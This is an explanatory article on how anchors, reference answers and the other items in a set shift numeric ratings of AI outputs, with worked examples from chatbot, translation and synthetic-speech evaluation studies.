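# Anchoring and scale-context effects in numeric ratings of AI outputs

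## How numbers and comparisons shift a rating

Anchoring and scale-context effects are shifts in a numeric rating caused by something other than the thing being rated. Psychologists have studied them for decades in judgments of weights, prices, happiness and pain. They now matter for artificial intelligence because developers compare and train systems using ratings, which people or language models give to outputs such as chatbot replies and clips of synthetic speech. A reply's score of 4 out of 5 may depend only partly on the reply. It can also depend on a score the rater saw a minute earlier, the quality of the other replies in the batch, or the number of steps on the scale.

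A reference point is anything a rater sees or remembers and compares an output with when choosing a rating. It can be a number or another output. A number tends to pull the rating toward itself, while a better output alongside tends to lower the rating.

### What a rating is

A numeric rating is a judgment on a scale that has no physical unit. If two thermometers disagree, a technician can find out which is wrong, but there is no equivalent check for whether a reply deserves a 4 for helpfulness. The rater has to decide what a 4 means, partly from the instructions and partly from whatever other information is available.

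The most familiar format is the Likert-type scale, a short row of ordered options, usually five or seven, from which the rater picks one. Each option often has a level description, which is text defining the score, such as "5 = fully correct". Magnitude estimation has no upper limit. In its usual form, the experimenter gives one item a fixed value, say 100, and the rater scores other items in proportion to it, so a reply twice as good gets 200 and one half as good gets 50. Tests of synthetic speech commonly use a mean opinion score (MOS). Each listener rates a clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the experimenters average the ratings. If five listeners give 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the MOS is 4.0.

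An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the scoring instructions, and the model generates a score as text, sometimes after a paragraph of reasons. Some set-ups instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so 70% on 4 and 30% on 5 gives 4.3. Any part of the prompt can affect the result, including material the developer added for another purpose.

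A rating in any of these formats reflects both how good the rater finds the item and how the rater uses numbers, so interpreting it always requires assumptions about the rating process. In *Scaling of Ratings*, a review for the US Forest Service, Brown and Daniel compare several ways of turning raw ratings into scale values by the assumptions each requires. For example, taking the simple mean across raters treats one person's 4 as equal to another's. Standardizing the scores (subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's own spread) avoids this assumption, but it works only if the raters saw sets of roughly equal quality.

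Researchers often check ratings by asking how closely the raters agree. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(noise))

V(items) is the variance due to differences in quality between items, V(raters) is the variance due to differences in harshness between raters, and V(noise) is the remaining variance. With values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the ICC is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. Some versions drop V(raters) from the denominator, so a uniformly harsh rater doesn't lower the ICC. Ratings with a high ICC can still be wrong, because a reference point shared by all the raters can shift every score while reducing V(raters).

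### The wheel experiment and three explanations

Anchoring is the tendency of judgments to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

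Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number and move away from it but stop too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes people trying values further and further from the anchor until they reach one plausible enough to select. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% believable will therefore stop near 25% when starting from 10%, and near 45% when starting from 65%. People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250, compared with 512 when the same product was written from 1 up to 8. The students had time for only the first few steps and extrapolated too little from the result, so both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

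A different explanation is that the anchor affects the estimate through memory. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it might be 65%, which brings to mind facts consistent with that figure, such as how many African countries there are. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, called this selective accessibility.

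Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that the number distorts the response scale instead. A person might ordinarily estimate a giraffe's weight at 1,000 pounds. If they have just been thinking about a much smaller weight, 1,000 pounds seems too heavy for a giraffe, so they give a lower figure. Their idea of how heavy a giraffe is stays the same, but they now use a smaller number to express it.

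Scale distortion is the most awkward of these explanations for ratings, because the number can move while the rater's opinion stays the same. Insufficient adjustment and selective recall, by contrast, change what the person believes about the item. Pounds have a fixed meaning outside the experiment, which limits how far the distortion can go, but a 4 for helpfulness means whatever the rater currently takes it to mean. Two raters with the same opinion of a reply could give it a 3 and a 4, and an analyst would record a disagreement that does not exist. If every item in a session is rated on the same distorted scale, the items keep their order, but their scores cannot be reliably compared with scores from another session.

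In principle, asking raters to choose between two items instead of scoring them can distinguish a changed opinion from a distorted scale, because only a changed opinion should alter any of their choices.

### A random number and another person's pain

In most anchoring experiments, people estimate facts that somebody could look up. An experiment on pain comes closer to rating AI outputs, because it used a bounded scale and a question with no recorded answer. Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, analysed responses from 385 people recruited online. Everyone read about Steve, a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash, and rated his pain on a typical day from 0 to 10. Before rating, one group spun a virtual wheel programmed to stop at 8, and another spun one programmed to stop at 2. Both groups then said whether Steve's pain was higher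 than, lower than or equal to that number. One control group spun a wheel of letters, and another did not spin a wheel.

The median rating was 8 after the high wheel, 6 after the low wheel and 7 in both control groups. The wheel's number had no connection to the patient, yet it produced a two-point difference between the high and low groups on an eleven-point scale.

The high-wheel group differed significantly from the people who had spun letters but not from those who had spun nothing, so the evidence for an upward pull is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the two number wheels. Also, 39% of the people who had spun an 8 answered exactly 8, compared with 18% of those who had spun a letter. Adjustment or distortion could produce that pattern, but so could inattentive participants repeating the last number they saw, as Lewinson and Katz point out.

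They also asked people whether the wheel had influenced them. About a third of the high-wheel group and a fifth of the low-wheel group said yes, and the groups differed significantly only among people who said yes. This may not mean that raters can notice and report anchoring. The difference among people who denied any influence was also close to significant (p = .07), and a person who has just typed an 8 after spinning an 8 may simply infer that the wheel influenced them.

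The people who had first rated Steve's pain without spinning a wheel later reread the story, spun the wheel that stopped at 8, and rated his pain again. Their median rating stayed at 7, apparently because they used their first rating as a reference point and ignored the wheel.

### What has replicated

The basic anchoring effect is among the most reliable in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested thirteen published effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first of the "Many Labs" projects. They included four anchoring questions: the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four produced a significant effect in the expected direction in all 36 samples. The gaps between the groups given high and low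 anchors ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large.

Warning people about anchoring does little to prevent it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) explained anchoring to 78 participants and asked them not to let the numbers influence them, but still found the effect on 14 of 17 questions. They then tried four ways of scoring susceptibility to see whether some people were consistently more prone to anchoring than others. The best method had a reliability of 0.15, where 1 is perfect, so there is currently no dependable way to select raters who resist anchors.

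The effect is less reliable when nothing links the number to the answer. In nearly all of these experiments, people had to compare the number with the answer or received it as information about the answer. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a number would pull an estimate without such a link. Students drew a slip of paper marked 1,930. Some compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then all of them estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. Wilson and colleagues reported that the number raised the estimates even when students had compared it only with the number of physicians. Later attempts to show this looser effect have mostly failed, according to a review by Bahník (2021) in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. An item number in the corner of a rating screen is therefore probably harmless,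 while a score that raters have to consider as a possible score for the output in front of them is the kind of number that reliably affects ratings.

The evidence for the explanations is much weaker than the evidence for the effect. Selective recall was the leading explanation for years, until Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and did not find its characteristic pattern. Insufficient adjustment predicts that people in a hurry will stop closer to the anchor, because they have less time to move away from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, formalized this prediction, tested it in four studies with 898 participants, and could not confirm it.

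Scale distortion has some good evidence behind it. As Bahník recounts, Frederick and Mochon found that a price shifts people's estimates of a camera's price about equally whether they first compare it with the camera or with a GPS device, as expected if the number affects how people use the scale and not their beliefs about cameras. But any distortion should be brief, because the next number on the same scale should overwrite it. Bahník tested this in Prague by having 512 people compare thirteen objects, among them the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with thirteen random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres. They estimated the sizes only after all thirteen comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres came between each number and its estimate. The numbers still affected the estimates. Moving an anchor from the bottom of its range to the top raised the estimate by about 234 metres. The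 anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect, at around 18 metres with a margin of error that included zero.

So scale distortion cannot be the main cause of anchoring in that task, unless people remembered each number and recalled it when they made the estimate. Bahník leaves room for a smaller role, because scale distortion is still the best explanation of sequential effects, in which a person's estimate for one object shifts their estimate for the next. A rating session is such a sequence. In the Prague data, this carry-over, if it was real, was much weaker than ordinary anchoring.

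A choice test would show whether an anchor changes a rater's opinion or only the number they give, but it has hardly been tried on ratings. The closest evidence comes from studies by Röseler and colleagues. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies that replaced the usual typed estimate with a visual scale or a choice between two options, which would fit an effect that mostly arises when people produce a number. This support is weak because those two studies also changed the classical procedure to speed up answers, which may have weakened the anchor for other reasons.

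### When following the number makes sense

Calling anchoring a bias assumes that the number carried no information, but often it did. Wilson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which real-estate agents appraised a house higher when the packet they read gave a higher listing price. Listing prices usually have something to do with value, so the agents had good reason to use them. The same objection applies to the Many Labs questions. Klein and colleagues gave participants the anchor as information instead of asking them to compare the population of Chicago with an arbitrary figure. One group learned that the city has more than 200,000 people and another that it has fewer than 5 million. Both statements are true, and a sensible person who knows little about Chicago would use either one. The very large effects in that project are therefore poor evidence that people follow numbers they know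 to be meaningless.

People can draw information even from a response scale. Klein and colleagues also replicated an effect of scale options on reports of daily television viewing. Some participants chose from options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others chose from options that started where the first set ended. More people reported watching over two and a half hours when they were given the higher options. People apparently take the middle of a scale to be normal, and whoever wrote the scale may well have intended that.

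How far a rater should move toward a number they have seen depends on how informative that number is about the reply's quality. A number from a wheel of fortune should not move the rating at all. Suppose instead that a rater thinks a reply deserves a 3 and then sees that a colleague gave it a 5. If the two are equally reliable, the best single guess at the reply's quality is the average, 4. If the colleague's scores have twice the variance, the colleague's score should get half the weight of the rater's own, and the best guess is (3 + 0.5 × 5) / 1.5, or about 3.7.

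Even random numbers seem to influence people's judgments, though the evidence is more mixed than the fame of the wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests. Bahník told participants the range of the random numbers and displayed them on a kind of slot machine, and the numbers still shifted their answers. But participants could not check that the machine was honest, and some may have suspected that the experimenter had chosen the numbers for a reason. At least two experiments found no effect when experimenters rolled real dice in front of people before asking what price they would accept for a product. Together, these results suggest that people are influenced by numbers they think might be informative, and that they readily think a number might be.

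For ratings, the objection is only partly right. A rater who moves from 3 to 4 after seeing a colleague's 5 may have made the best possible guess about the reply, but people who collect ratings usually want independent opinions to average. The independent scores here, 5 and 3, average 4. After the second rater adjusts, the recorded scores are 5 and 4, which average 4.5. The first rater's opinion has then been counted one and a half times, and this can't be seen in the data.

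### The other items in the set

Outputs can also shift a rating without any number in sight. The psychologist Allen Parducci studied how the rating of one item depends on the items around it, and his range-frequency theory reduces the dependence to two quantities. One is the item's position in the range, R: its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between worst and best. The other is its rank position, F: the share of the other items that it beats. The judgment J, which runs from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of the two:

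J = wR + (1 − w)F

The weight w is how much the rater considers distance from the extremes relative to rank. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating is 1 + 4J.

For example, an item of quality 60, in arbitrary units, might be in a set with items of quality 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100, with w = 0.5. The item lies 60% of the way up the range, so R = 0.6, and it ranks above one of the five others, so F = 0.2. This gives J = 0.4 and a rating of 2.6. If an item of quality 50 replaces the one of quality 0, the range becomes 50 to 100 and R drops to 0.2. F is still 0.2, so the rating falls by 0.8 points to 1.8, although the item itself has not changed. A change in rank alone can also shift the rating. If the other items in the original set were 0, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the range would still be 0 to 100, but the item would rank above four of the five others. F would then be 0.8, and the rating would be 3.8 instead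 of 2.6.

Under the formula, the worst item in any set has R = 0 and F = 0 and gets a 1, and the best gets a 5, however good or bad the whole set is. This is the pure form of the range effect, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale whatever the range of quality. Listening tests of synthetic speech show a good deal of this effect, but it is seldom complete, presumably because raters remember outputs from before the session. A garbled clip heard last week can set the bottom of the range as well as one played today. An LLM judge that sees a single output per prompt has no earlier outputs to draw on, so its comparison set can only be what the prompt contains plus whatever standard it learned in training.

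When people or models grade AI outputs, they are often first shown an excellent answer marked with a 5. Anchoring predicts that the 5 will pull the next rating up, while range-frequency theory predicts that comparison with the excellent answer will push it down. Neither theory predicts which effect is stronger.

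## People rating chatbot replies against a reply marked 100

Starting in 2018, some researchers asked raters to score machine-written text next to a human-written text marked 100. The human text serves as a reference answer. A reference answer responds to the same question and is shown to raters for comparison, sometimes with a score. The researchers used this method to get better agreement between raters.

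The method came from Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowd workers rate each output. They compared a six-point Likert scale; magnitude estimation, in which raters score each output against a reference text with a fixed value; and RankME, in which raters also score the systems' outputs relative to one another. When raters judged each quality in a separate task, their agreement on naturalness, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.12 on the Likert scale, 0.27 with magnitude estimation and 0.42 with RankME. For overall quality, the figures were 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68. The main exception was informativeness when raters judged every quality in one task, with an ICC of 0.93 on the Likert scale and 0.72 with RankME.

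These gains may have little to do with the reference. Magnitude estimation both added a reference and removed the Likert scale's fixed steps. RankME kept the reference and added comparison between outputs. None of the three methods used an open scale without a reference, so the experiment could not isolate the reference's effect.

The practice spread anyway. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to judge 20 competing systems and a baseline, and *Non-neural Models Matter* (2022) still told raters to assume that the reference text scored 100.

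### The experiment

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, suspected that raters agreed more because the 100 anchored all of them. They trained three small chatbots on Reddit conversations, using neural network designs older than today's large language models (a basic sequence-to-sequence model, HRED and THRED). They recruited 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate 50 sets of replies, each containing one from each chatbot. The workers scored readability (fluency and grammar) and coherence (relevance to the conversation).

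All the workers saw the conversation so far. Just over half also saw the reply from the original Reddit thread, marked 100 for readability and 100 for coherence. The others saw neither the reply nor its scores. In both conditions, some workers scored the two qualities on one screen and the rest scored them on two successive screens, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

Ratings were higher when people had a reply marked 100 for reference. The mean rose from 58.92 to 72.94 on one screen and from 61.25 to 69.02 on two screens. Readability ratings changed more than coherence ratings, rising by about 18 points on one screen compared with about 10 for coherence.

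Agreement also rose in three of the four comparisons, but fell in the other. The last two columns of the table show estimates for a single rater, calculated from the published ICCs.

| Layout and quality | Group ICC, no reference | Group ICC, reference | Single rater, no reference | Single rater, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, readability | 0.74 | 0.921 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| One screen, coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
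| Two screens, readability | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Two screens, coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The conversion is needed because the published ICCs must describe the average of a whole group's ratings. Santhanam and colleagues report an ICC of −0.88 for one subgroup of seven people, but a single-rater ICC for seven people cannot fall below about −0.17. Averaging over k people divides the rater and noise variance by k, so a group ICC of R corresponds to a single-rater ICC of R / (k − (k − 1)R). By this estimate, individual raters agreed only weakly in all four groups, and the group ICC of 0.921 is high mostly because 22 people's ratings were averaged.

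The jump in agreement on coherence from 0.151 to 0.727 is the most striking result and probably the least trustworthy. Raters without a reference had reached 0.76 when both questions were on one screen, so moving the coherence question to its own screen apparently changed agreement more than adding the reference did. Some of that change could be spillover, because people who let readability guide their coherence scores will seem to agree about coherence. In the RankME experiment, Likert ratings of naturalness and quality had a correlation of 0.54 when raters gave them together and roughly zero when they gave them separately. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) also describes crowd workers giving similar ratings across criteria. But in a group of 18, a few people who misunderstood the question could also have lowered agreement a lot.

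### Why the ratings rose

The reply marked 100 may have raised ratings by showing people what range of numbers to use, rather than by anchoring them strongly enough to outweigh the unflattering comparison with a human reply. The scale was open-ended, and without a reference nothing fixed its unit. Suppose that 15 of 18 raters treat the scale as running to 100 and give an average of 70, while the other three treat it as running to 10 and give an average of 7. The group mean is then 59.5. If everyone saw a reply marked 100, those three would probably switch to larger numbers. If they also averaged 70, the group mean would rise to 70 without anyone changing their opinion of the chatbots, and agreement between raters would improve.

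Part of the gap between the one-screen groups may come from who was in them. In the group without a reference, five people had evaluated chatbot replies in earlier studies, and their mean rating was 38.36. The whole group averaged 58.92, so the other 13, all newcomers, must have averaged about 67. Newcomers who saw the reference averaged about 73, so the gap among newcomers was around 6 points, compared with 14 for everyone. Santhanam and colleagues took the low ratings as a sign that experienced raters are more prone to anchoring, but they found the opposite pattern on two screens. The low ratings could be explained just as well by those five people habitually using smaller numbers.

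The paper also compares fast and slow raters, but these comparisons deserve no weight because it reports conflicting group sizes. For one group, it lists 7 fast and 11 slow raters in one place and 11 fast and 7 slow in another.

Even if the reference did change how people judged the replies, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the text. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that raters saw both or neither, and planned a follow-up to test the two separately. The text alone might show people what a relevant reply looks like. The combination could have its own effect, because Reddit comments are often offhand, and a rater who sees an offhand comment marked 100 may rate the chatbots more generously.

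An earlier experiment came closer to varying only the number. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) showed the human reply to two groups of 40 raters. One group always saw it marked 100, while the other saw a different value for each conversation, set by a formula. Group ICCs for readability and coherence were 0.95 and 0.92 with the constant 100, and 0.83 and 0.81 with the changing values.

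Simple anchoring doesn't easily explain that result. If raters had followed the number, the changing values should have raised the ICC, because all raters would have scored the same conversations higher and the same ones lower. The drop fits better with 100 serving as a convenient unit, since most people find it easier to score a reply relative to 100 than relative to 63. Raters may also have differed in how much attention they paid to the automatic values, which correlated slightly negatively with human judgments. Neither group rated without a reference, and Santhanam and Shaikh published agreement figures but no mean ratings, so the size of any shift is unknown.

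The 2020 experiment also didn't include an independent measure of the replies' quality, so even with the higher agreement, there is no way to tell whether 59 or 73 was the better rating. Developers usually care more about which system comes first than about the exact score, but the experiment provides no evidence about ranking because Santhanam and colleagues pooled the ratings of all three chatbots.

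### Different references for the same translation

Machine translation allows a cleaner test of how a reference's text affects ratings, because one sentence can have several correct human translations. Raters who don't speak the source language often judge a machine's output by comparing it with one of these. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, rate the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations. Each group compared them with unscored references from a different team of professional translators, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning each output expressed.

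The mean ratings of the four groups were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One output was "But all this is beyond the control of you." It averaged 3.4 among raters who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control", 2.8 among those who saw "But you can't choose that", and 2.0 with the other two references. Fomicheva and Specia had picked the sentences whose automatic similarity scores varied most between references, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

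Ma, Graham and colleagues disputed the finding in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017). Fomicheva and Specia had reported that pairs of raters agreed significantly more when they shared a reference, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.197, against 0.163 when they didn't. Ma and colleagues found that Fomicheva and Specia had miscalculated the margins of error, and the corrected margins overlapped. They also pointed out that the average ratings of people who shared a reference could differ by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages.

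The first criticism is stronger than the second. Group averages should vary much less than individual averages. Within the four groups, the gap between the harshest and most lenient person ranged from 0.55 to 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters. Four groups of five such people would typically have averages spanning about 0.3 points, well below the observed 0.76. This calculation is rough, and harsher volunteers may have happened to be grouped together, but it suggests that the references affected the ratings.

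Ma and colleagues also ran their own test, in which crowd workers rated the same 100 translations, plus 70 from English to Spanish, against an ordinary reference and, in a separate round, against a corrected version of the machine's own output. A corrected version differs from the output only where the output is wrong, so raters have no reason to penalize legitimate differences in wording. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.89 for the Chinese sentences and 0.85 for the Spanish ones. Hardly any translation did well against one kind of reference and badly against the other, and one of the two clear exceptions came from a mistake in the reference.

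This is good evidence that an ordinary reference does not badly distort which translations look best. It is weaker evidence about the level of the ratings, because Ma and colleagues first standardized each rater's scores, which removes any tendency to rate everything lower against a particular reference. The two experiments are therefore more compatible than their conclusions make them seem, since changing the reference can shift all the ratings and leave most of the order intact.

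A shift in the level of ratings can still matter. At a 2019 translation competition, a claim that machines had matched humans from German to English rested on ratings in which raters compared a machine translation and a human translation, separately, with a second human translation as the reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that the human translator may have lost marks just for wording things differently from the reference.

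### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment with current chatbots. The effect of reference summaries on human ratings is also poorly understood, according to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared two sets of ratings of summaries from 12 systems. One set measured how well the summaries matched a reference summary, and the other measured how well they covered the important points of the original document. Across the systems, the two sets had a correlation of −0.25, so a system's score on one was a poor predictor of its score on the other. Because the raters had answered different questions, the result is a reason not to use similarity to a reference as a stand-in for quality, but it doesn't show that seeing a reference changes how raters answer the same question.

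The best later test of that comes from synthetic speech. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) studied a listening test in which people hear several versions of a sentence on one page and rate each from 0 to 100. Normally the page includes a human recording labelled as the reference, and the same recording appears unlabelled among the clips to rate. The researchers also ran a version with only the unlabelled copy. About 100 listeners took each version in Tamil, and slightly more in Hindi.

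With the labelled reference, the best Tamil system, StyleTTS 2, scored 71.38 and the human recording 85.22. Without it, the scores were 76.64 and 78.69, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 2. In Hindi, the gap between the best system, VITS, and the human recording fell from 16.5 points to 7.6, almost entirely because the human recording scored lower. The order of the three systems did not change in either language.

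This experiment, unlike the chatbot one, had an independent check. Fifteen listeners per language compared each system directly with the human recording, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 to +3. In Tamil they preferred StyleTTS 2 to the human recording by 0.24 points, and in Hindi they rated VITS only 0.10 points below it. The ratings without a labelled reference were therefore closer to these blind preferences. However, the human recording still scored marginally higher in Tamil, where the blind listeners had preferred StyleTTS 2.

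A labelled reference with no score lowered the best system's rating, at least in Tamil, whereas a reference marked 100 raised the chatbots' ratings. These results would fit a better example pushing ratings down and a high number pulling them up, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, the speech scale had fixed ends, so its listeners didn't need a reference to know what 100 meant.

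## The same speech systems rated among better competitors

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) tested whether listeners rate the same speech clips differently when the other clips in the test are better. They used BVCC, a collection of clips from 187 systems. Most of the systems are text-to-speech and voice-conversion programs from more than a decade of research competitions, and some are human recordings. In the original test, 304 listeners rated clips from all 187 systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi then recruited 200 new listeners and played them clips from only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems by original score.

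Each new listener took part in only one of these tests. Each time Cooper and Yamagishi halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of clips from each, so everyone rated between 176 and 187 clips. This kept the sessions about the same length, so the main things that changed were the other systems in the test and the listeners. They did not repeat the 187-system test with the new listeners, so any difference from the original test could come from either change or both.

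### What happened to the top eleven

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. This is the range effect, but it was far from complete. If listeners had simply spread the clips over the five options, the ratings would have been roughly even, but they still leaned strongly toward the top of the scale. Listeners must have brought some standard with them, probably ordinary speech. Five of the 11 "systems" were human recordings, although the instructions described every voice as computer-generated.

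| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Reliably different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original test, top 11 | Largest fall in any system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

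BC2011-G, a 2011 competition entry that came last among the 11, fell the most, by 1.28 points. In every test, the systems near the bottom lost the most and those near the top hardly changed. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. Listeners who were simply harsher would have lowered all the scores, so this pattern fits the range effect better.

Still, 1.28 points is probably too high an estimate of the range effect. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reused ratings from the 46-system test, and in that data BC2011-G ranked 34th. Stretching scores over the scale shouldn't change their order, so something else must have moved the system from the top 11 to 34th place. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original ranking was unreliable. The change of listeners may also have mattered. The new listeners were all native English speakers,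 and if they were more sensitive to odd intonation than the original group, they would have rated this system lower whichever systems it was rated alongside.

The two smallest tests give a cleaner estimate because they recruited listeners in the same way and collected the same number of ratings per system. BC2011-G scored 0.39 points lower when rated among 11 systems than among 23. This is only one system, and some of the gap could be due to chance differences between the 48 listeners in one test and the 24 in the other, but 0.39 points is a large shift on a five-point scale.

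The top 11 systems make 55 pairs. Listeners reliably separated two of these pairs in the original test and 25 in the smallest. Narrowing the set probably helped people use more of the scale for small differences, but the smaller tests also collected more ratings per system, which makes small differences easier to detect. The best evidence for an effect of narrowing is therefore the 93-system test, in which listeners separated 11 pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as in the original. The number of separated pairs did not rise between the tests of 23 and 11 systems, where the number of ratings was equal. Cooper and Yamagishi think listeners may have found all the perceptible differences by then.

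The rank correlation of 0.31 in the table doesn't prove that changing the competitors reversed any true ranking. A value of 1 would mean that the 11 systems kept their original order, and 0 that the new order was unrelated to the old one. But the original test had failed to separate 53 of the 55 pairs of systems, so much of the original order could have been due to chance. The two pairs that it did separate kept their order in the new tests.

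Chance in the original order doesn't explain everything, however. It should have weakened the correlation with all four new tests about equally, but the correlation fell steadily as the set narrowed. That trend may be partly luck, because each correlation is imprecise with only 11 systems. People may also listen for different things when the obvious flaws are gone.

Some evidence for this comes from music. Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of stereo processing*, asked 16 music-production students to rate excerpts with artificial distortion applied to the stereo channels in two ways. For some of the pop and R&B excerpts, the two versions got similar scores when they appeared on separate pages but significantly different scores when they appeared side by side. Dick and colleagues concluded that listeners mostly judge tone colour, and attend to the stereo image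 only when the tone colour is similar. If so, narrowing the comparison can change which quality people rate as well as the numbers they use.

Adding better competitors can also hide differences between the original systems. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a 2022 experiment in which Le Maguer, King and Harte had people rate three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern neural ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. They kept their order, but a difference between two of them was no longer significant, presumably because listeners used most of the scale to separate the old systems from the new ones.

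### Adding the same good and bad samples to every test

Including some of the same samples in every test is one way to keep a rating scale consistent. MUSHRA, the 0-to-100 listening test that Varadhan and colleagues modified in their work on Tamil and Hindi speech, includes such samples for both ends of the scale. It has an unlabelled copy of the reference, called the hidden reference, which should score 100. It also has at least one deliberately degraded copy, usually with all the sound above 3.5 or 7 kHz filtered out. Audio engineers call the degraded copies anchors, but they are audio samples with no number attached.

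In *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, Zieliński (2015) had 120 untrained listeners rate eleven versions of a jazz-rock excerpt that differed only in how much treble he had filtered out. Six versions, including the hidden reference and both degraded copies, were the same for everyone. The other five were all fairly good for half of the listeners and all fairly poor for the other half.

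Scores at the two ends of the scale barely differed between the groups, but the 7 kHz copy, one of the samples meant to steady the scale, scored 27.3 points higher among poor versions than among good ones. Listeners had apparently spaced the versions too evenly. The 7 kHz copy was ninth best in the good set and fourth best in the poor set, so even spacing from 0 to 100 would have given it scores of 20 and 70, a gap of 50 points. The actual gap was a little more than half of that. In range-frequency theory, this means rank affected scores slightly more than distance from the extremes did.

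The bias was no smaller with a single slider on the screen, although Zieliński had suspected that a row of sliders encouraged people to spread them out. He also cites experiments from 2007 in which the same bias moved experienced listeners' scores by up to 22% of the scale, and changing the range of quality moved scores by up to 13%. Verbal labels don't seem to be the main cause either. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) compared labelled and unlabelled scales with more than 120 listeners and found that a lopsided set of clips distorted the scale more than the labels did.

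Fixed samples can therefore fix the ends of the scale without determining the ratings in between. The low-quality samples also need flaws similar to those of the systems being tested. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) describes a pilot test of generative speech codecs, programs that compress speech and then reconstruct it. Participants found it hard to judge the codecs against a muffled recording because the codecs' flaws were different, so the researchers replaced the muffled recording with a heavily compressed one.

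Text-to-speech has no standard degraded sample. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) says that a true MUSHRA test for it therefore does not exist, and that scores from tests called MUSHRA are as relative as a MOS. Another approach is to play examples before the rating starts. *Physiology-Informed Audio Quality and Listening Effort Estimation* (2026) began each session with clips covering every type and level of distortion, after ratings in a pilot had drifted toward extremes that the listeners never heard.

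### The falling scores of Tacotron 2

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) reported a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.53 for Tacotron 2, Google's text-to-speech system, and 4.58 for professional recordings. Other researchers later reported lower scores for Tacotron 2: 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022.

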